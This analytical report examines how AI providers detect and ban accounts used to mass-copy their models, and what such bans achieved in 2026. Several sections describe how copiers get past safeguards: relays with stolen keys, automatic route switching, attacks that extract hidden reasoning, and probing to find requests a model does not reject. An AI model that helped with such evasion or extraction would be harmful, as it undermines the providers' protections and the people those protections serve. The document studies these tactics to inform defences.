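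Relays do get past such checks. Anthropic reports that relays open accounts with false identities and stolen or fake credit cards, and Qian described agents who recruit people to take the checks in person. Relays also use stolen API keys that belong to legitimate companies. A thief with such a key may not need to pass any check, because the owner has already done so. In one case, criminals used a key stolen from one victim for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the provider had treated the key's owner as part of the criminals' network, it would have punished the victim.

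### Restricted programmes for sensitive work

A provider can let everyone use the ordinary service and ask for much stronger proof from the few who need dangerous capabilities. Anthropic considers this the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. It cites a researcher who used Claude to build a collection of animal venoms and then a program to optimise toxins. The researcher's stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the same tools could have produced paralysing agents. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of the work through. It was designed to keep novices away from known weapons, and the queries weren't enough to determine what an expert meant to do with a new compound.

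A passport check wouldn't settle whether to grant access, because the researcher seems to have been a real scientist working in a state-supported programme. Anthropic was worried partly about the country, where international assessments had raised concerns about weapons research on this class of toxins. A restricted programme therefore has to examine the institution and the project as well as the person, which is possible for a few hundred laboratories but far too slow for millions of customers.

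Membership in a provider's access programme may not protect a customer from the provider's other detectors. The ChatGPT Pro subscriber who lost an account on 7 November said they belonged to OpenAI's cybersecurity access programme and signed in with a physical security key, according to IT之家. If this is true, OpenAI closed the account even though it had already checked something about the customer.

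### Shared homes and offices

Linking accounts can lead a service to ban people only because they share something with a rule-breaker. A family may have one computer and one card, and students in a shared flat may have one connection and the same coursework. Under OpenAI's account-sharing policy, each account is for one person and anyone else should open their own. A family of four that follows this rule and pays for four subscriptions could reach the reported device limit. RBC-Ukraine reports that families in this position have to contact customer support, which suggests that OpenAI expected the problem.

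Operators can reduce these mistakes by giving little weight to details that families and colleagues normally share. SynchroTrap didn't flag people merely for sharing an address with 100,000 others. They also had to act at the same times. Operators can also treat a link to a banned account as a reason to investigate, and ban the linked account only if it has broken a rule itself. This would help someone who had bought a used laptop or received a recycled phone number, but it would leave some of an abuser's unused accounts open and lose much of the benefit of a group ban.

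A customer who is told only that their account is "related" to a closed one can deny the link but can't explain it without knowing what it is. Providers have a reason to be vague, because abusers could use a full explanation to work out which details to change. But providers could at least name the type of link, such as a shared card or device. Abusers would probably learn only a little from this, since the same few types appear in published research.

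### Anonymity and people without papers

An identity check connects a person's legal name to everything they ask. Someone with questions about an illness, an abusive partner or their own government may decide not to ask them. A service's promise not to misuse the records doesn't help if someone steals them or a court orders the service to hand them over.

A service can limit each customer to one account without knowing their name. Friedman and Resnick proposed that an intermediary give each person a single certificate for a given service, using cryptography that prevents even the intermediary from connecting the certificate to the name the person then uses on the service. The service would know that a banned customer couldn't get another certificate, but not who the customer was. Somebody would still have to check each person's identity once, so people using borrowed identity documents would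 remain a problem. A mistaken ban would also be much harder to escape than it is now, so the scheme would be a poor choice for a service that bans people carelessly.

Some people have no acceptable identity documents, including refugees whose papers have expired and teenagers who have never needed any. Others have valid papers from a country the provider doesn't accept, like the Russian users whose complaints Meduza collected. Even an age check can end in a closed account, and OpenAI's help centre has a page for people who didn't verify their age in time. Providers can accept other forms of proof, or require papers only for sensitive features so that people without them can still use the ordinary service. Each alternative gives abusers another way in, but that risk seems acceptable for everyday uses such as homework or letters.

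### Naming users from their metadata

Anthropic's public account of how it traced copying campaigns to particular laboratories also raised a privacy concern. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says it has identified thousands of 'fraudulent accounts' taking Claude* quotes a user of the social network X who thought this sounded like Anthropic was announcing that it could easily de-anonymise its users. The concern is fair, because the same records that identify a laboratory's senior staff could identify a journalist or an employee about to report wrongdoing.

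Providers can answer that they need these records to run the service and that organised fraud justifies an investigation, but the investigations can reach well beyond fraud. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also saw queries from people who had never chosen to use Claude, because Moonshot had secretly passed on requests from users of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic's report describes what some of these users were working on, including an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company. Anthropic argues that such observations can help governments understand threats, but they also mean that a foreign company read the engineer's work and published a description of it.

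Deleting records sooner would reduce this risk, but it would also make linking harder. Software that compares a week of activity needs a week of records, and Anthropic complains that some researchers have abused arrangements under which it keeps no data. A provider could keep card fingerprints and login times for longer than the text of conversations, and let staff read the text only after other evidence raises suspicion. It could still link the accounts in the invented example through their cards, devices and hours. Without their common prompts, though, A and B would score only 4 under those weights, which is no longer enough to connect them.

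## What have bans achieved against the mass copying of models?

Between February and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published four reports of mass copying, all of which mention account bans. The companies disclosed much less about how many answers the copiers had collected before the bans, or how soon they returned afterward. Outsiders therefore have to judge the bans mostly from other figures, such as the size of later campaigns.

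### Three companies in February

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a query and its answer) to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The exchanges came from about 24,000 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

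The copiers could be identified by their prompts, which were repetitive and concentrated on a few skills worth copying, such as programming and using software tools. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Any customer might send it once, but copiers sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic gave no dates for the detection or the bans, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 13 million exchanges it could have prevented by acting sooner.

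Many of the copiers' queries arrived through relays. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' queries with those of other customers. Anthropic acknowledged that when it banned one account, a new one took its place. It also tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the kinds most often set up fraudulently.

### Seven companies in September

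By September Anthropic had linked seven Chinese companies to copying, including the three from February.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
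| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | None | No figure |

In two weeks of July, DeepSeek sent about 80 times as many queries as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Better detection may explain part of that increase, and the February figures cover an unknown period. But the earlier bans hadn't ended DeepSeek's or Moonshot's access.

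In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Because customers wrote these requests for their own purposes, the requests probably varied much more than the template prompts described in February, so a search for repeated prompts would find fewer of them.

After Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second. This is the clearest evidence of what follows a ban. Other companies had arrangements that are harder to ban. MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so closing every account SenseTime held would not affect those purchases.

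### OpenAI's July campaign

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, concerns attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, the text in which a language model works through a problem before giving its final answer. OpenAI normally shows customers only a summary of this text, because the full version is valuable training material for anyone trying to copy the model.

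The attempts to copy OpenAI's models began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent OpenAI 16,000 requests that fitted the same extraction pattern. OpenAI then searched for related prompts and found a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. It had "fully disrupted" the cluster by 28 July, three days after the peak but four weeks after the first activity.

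OpenAI banned or restricted the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and fixed the weakness the operators had tried to exploit. It also worked with other companies whose services some of the accounts had used to reach its models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate for the requests, which were "not necessarily successful". The campaign may therefore have produced thousands of useful records or hardly any.

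The repair may have mattered more than the bans. Independent researchers had found a related weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. After the companies acknowledged their report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks, although nobody had banned them. A repair stops everyone who uses the method, including people whose accounts the provider hasn't discovered.

### Thousands of accounts a week

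OpenAI addressed copying again on 20 November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It had detected several copying campaigns during the year and was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The pace had risen considerably over the summer. OpenAI attributed some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

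新智元 reports that OpenAI closes whole networks of accounts, and that it wants copiers to get less material, pay more for it and work more slowly. This is a more realistic aim than stopping them.

The number of accounts OpenAI bans each week doesn't show how well the bans work against mass copying. A high number can mean that OpenAI finds most of the copiers' accounts, or that the copiers can easily buy more. If an account costs $2, replacing 10,000 a week would cost $20,000, a small expense for a large technology company. At $50 each, it would cost $500,000. Relays plan for these losses. CNAS found that CloseAI, a relay that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists a "ban cost" alongside its ordinary operating expenses.

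### How little each account sends

Dividing queries by accounts gives the average use per account. The last column assumes all the accounts were active for the whole period. For Zhipu, the table also assumes all the queries counted went through the 273 accounts.

| Campaign | Accounts | Queries | Period | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | Unknown | About 670 | Unknown |
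| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 270 | About 13 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 2,800 | About 280 |
| Moonshot, customers' requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 56 | About 6 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 | About 860 |
| OpenAI's July peak | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 days | At most 4 | At most 2 |

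A limit of 1,000 queries a day per account would not have stopped the average account in any campaign whose length is known. A limit of 100 would have cut Alibaba's busiest day from nearly 3 million queries to about 350,000, unless Alibaba acquired more accounts. To make up the difference, Alibaba would have needed about 26,500 more accounts, which would cost $53,000 at $2 each. The 100-query limit would also interrupt an honest programmer whose software sends several hundred queries in an afternoon, and it would not have affected the average account in the July peak.

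Four queries in two days look like someone trying out a chatbot, and are far below the 50 queries that Chen and colleagues' per-account design needs. OpenAI noticed these accounts because queries from different accounts followed the same pattern. A low limit per account can make copying more expensive, but the provider still has to compare accounts to find a campaign that stays under the limit.

These averages may make limits look less effective than they are, because a few accounts may have sent most of the queries. Suppose 300 of Moonshot's 5,380 accounts sent 900 queries each and the other 5,080 sent six each. The total would still be about 300,000, but a limit of 200 queries per account over the ten days would have blocked 210,000 of them. The counts also exclude any other queries the accounts sent. If a relay's ordinary customers were using the same accounts, they would reach a limit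 on all queries sooner.

The February average hides a similar difference. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If there were fewer than 1,000, each averaged at least 3,400 exchanges. In the later ten-day case, the average was 56. At $2 per account, the cost of accounts would rise from at most 0.06 cents per query to about 3.6 cents. Bans may have forced Moonshot to make fewer exchanges per account, which would be an achievement. But the two operations had different purposes, and the February accounts may have been in use for longer.

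### Switching to another route

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory issued in September, describes what copiers do when a provider blocks them. It names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name outside China. They reach American models through the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, routing services and relays. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. When a provider tries to block one route, software automatically switches the queries to another.

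Suppose a copier has four routes and each is closed 90% of the time. If the closures are independent, all four are closed at once only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time, so the copier has at least one working route about a third of the time. Providers could do better by closing the routes at the same time, but each provider sees only the queries that reach its own computers.

The agencies recommend three measures. The first is better detection of suspicious prompts, accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and volumes typical of a large company. These usage patterns would fit Alibaba's busiest day much better than OpenAI's July peak, when each user sent only a few of the suspicious requests.

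The second measure is for a provider that suspects copying to alter its answers subtly so that they are less useful as training data. The third is for model developers, cloud platforms and routing services to compare what they find. CNAS reports that legal uncertainty slows this exchange in the United States. Companies worry about competition law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' communications. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashed signals that would let two providers discover they were dealing with the same campaign without showing each other the prompts.

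### Who was behind the accounts?

A provider can close an account for breaking its rules without knowing who controls the account. The provider needs much better evidence to accuse a company publicly, and so does a government to impose the sanctions CNAS recommends.

China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, called the American accusations groundless and stigmatising and urged Washington to stop, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). Moonshot had denied in July creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation. According to Tom's Hardware, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, considered it "too early" at that point to judge whether Moonshot had copied from his company.

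By the end of September OpenAI had attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to individuals associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company cited no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to say more "for security reasons". Publishing the evidence could help copiers hide their next campaign, but without it nobody else can check the claim. "Associated with" also leaves open whether Moonshot ordered the activity. OpenAI didn't know whether all the operators belonged to the same group. Some of the first requests could have come from people with no interest in copying, since the independent researchers ran their tests in early July.

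Anthropic has given more reasons for its attributions. In February it cited matching IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure signs and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. Outsiders can't inspect those records either. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI both linked people at Moonshot to attempts to extract hidden reasoning during the summer of 2026, which makes a simple mistake less likely. But both companies compete with Moonshot and may have seen each other's findings, so their conclusions aren't fully independent.

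The joint advisory has at least one problem with its dates. It states that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared in January. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version or a different model, but the published dates cannot all be right. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. Anyone can download and run that model, so no account ban could have prevented this.

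It can also be hard to tell from the queries alone whether someone is copying, because a laboratory that only wants to compare Claude with its own model may also send thousands of similar prompts. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, described the February figures as interactions that Anthropic "judged to be" distillation attempts. Toner classed the copying itself as a breach of the companies' terms of service. Opening accounts with stolen cards or keys is more serious, and CNAS considers some of this conduct likely to be criminal under American law.

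Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, objects that distillation is a standard technique and that using commercial models for it has always been a grey area. His institute's Olmo models are partly distilled from closed models, and Elon Musk's company xAI distilled from OpenAI. When asked about this in court, Musk said that AI companies generally do it. This suggests that a provider enforcing its terms consistently would have to act against some American companies too, though it doesn't justify the use of false identities.

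### How much copying did the bans prevent?

Measuring what a ban achieved requires knowing how many useful answers the copier had collected before the ban, how soon the copier returned, and how many more answers the copier would have collected without the ban. OpenAI's July campaign comes closest to providing this information, with start and end dates, but the number of successful extractions is missing.

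Anthropic's findings suggest that its bans often came too late. The company found that distillation can considerably improve a model's programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected. It also reports that Alibaba trained three versions of its Qwen model on the records. If so, the bans may have reduced how much data Alibaba got, but they left it with enough to be useful.

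The amount of text gives another rough indication. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 (to train an existing model further on selected examples). A third of the total would be 8 to 21 times that amount, which is less than the orders of magnitude that CNAS claims. The three companies also didn't take equal shares. If exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek's share would be only 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data, and MiniMax's would be 118 to 314 billion.

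Nobody knows how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models. According to CNAS, a direct test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question, because the pattern has more than one possible explanation. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, which could result from distillation or from companies spending their limited resources on skills they can sell.

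CNAS concludes from the size of the campaigns that copying must be worthwhile for the companies behind them. Similarly, if copiers maintain thousands of accounts and software for switching routes, they presumably expect bans, and these precautions cost money they could otherwise spend on queries. Bans therefore probably have some effect, but this reasoning doesn't show how large it is.

The providers also have an interest in how people interpret these figures. Anthropic used the February campaigns to argue for controls on chip exports, and OpenAI has asked Congress for legislation and stricter export controls, according to 新智元. Reports of large campaigns support these requests, and reports of successful disruptions reassure customers and investors. The published counts may be accurate, but the companies chose which ones to publish.

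### Making the answers less useful

A provider can also reduce what a copier learns from each answer. Both companies already do this by replacing a model's hidden reasoning with a summary. This protection applies to every account, including those of copiers the provider hasn't recognised. It also limits what buyers such as SenseTime can get, because a relay can't sell reasoning that its customers never received.

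OpenAI tested its safeguards using six models to run automated attacks that adapted to the target model's responses. In the main test, the attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November with stronger safeguards. In a second test, they tried to recover reasoning from the current request, and the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

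Success rates like these also change what a ban is worth. Dividing the identity cost per query, *c*/*n*, by the probability *s* that an attempt succeeds gives the average cost of accounts per successful extraction:

*c* / (*n* × *s*)

The table uses an invented price of $2 per account. For queries per account, it uses the lowest number from the campaigns above and the February average.

| Attempts per account | Cost per success at 54.0% | Cost per success at 0.2% |
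|---|---|---|
| 670 | $0.006 | $1.49 |
| 4 | $0.93 | $250 |

Stronger protection multiplies a copier's cost by 270, and banning the account after four attempts instead of 670 multiplies it by about 170. Together they raise it from less than a cent to $250. Bans that would hardly trouble a copier on their own can therefore become expensive when a provider combines them with stronger protection.

This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a determined copier would try to improve the odds. Anthropic describes a laboratory that tested different techniques in more than 12,000 requests. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory used the few that worked to launch a larger campaign. An average of 0.2% could include one method that works much more often. OpenAI also designed both the protection and the test, and outsiders haven't repeated the test.

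Hiding a model's reasoning still lets copiers see its final answers, which may be enough for much of the copying. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw the answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers see. After the first round of training, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better. According to OKdiario, after further training it did better only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking skills.

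The agencies' second recommendation, altering answers, could make even the visible text less useful for copying a model. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing from several likely next tokens, and *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes choosing them so that a student model trained on the text performs worse. In tests on mathematics problems, students learned much less from these texts than from ordinary ones, even when the original model solved the same number of problems with both methods. In one example from a talk on the method, the original model solved 80% of the problems, and the change lowered the student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%.

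The student model still learned something, and the texts contained oddities such as fragments of computer jargon in a question about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that copiers could get around the method by filtering the texts. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies already check the quality of answers for signs of such countermeasures. The alterations must therefore be large enough to spoil the training but small enough to pass inspection. Honest customers wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers.

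Copiers can also move to a less protected model. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff then switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they considered less protected. OpenAI is extending some of its new safeguards to GPT-6 Astra and plans to give models hosted by its partners the same protection as those on its own service.

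Anthropic saw no copying attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are open only to users on an allowlist. A copier therefore can't get in just by opening another account. To protect Claude's public models the same way, Anthropic would have to refuse most of the customers who pay for them.
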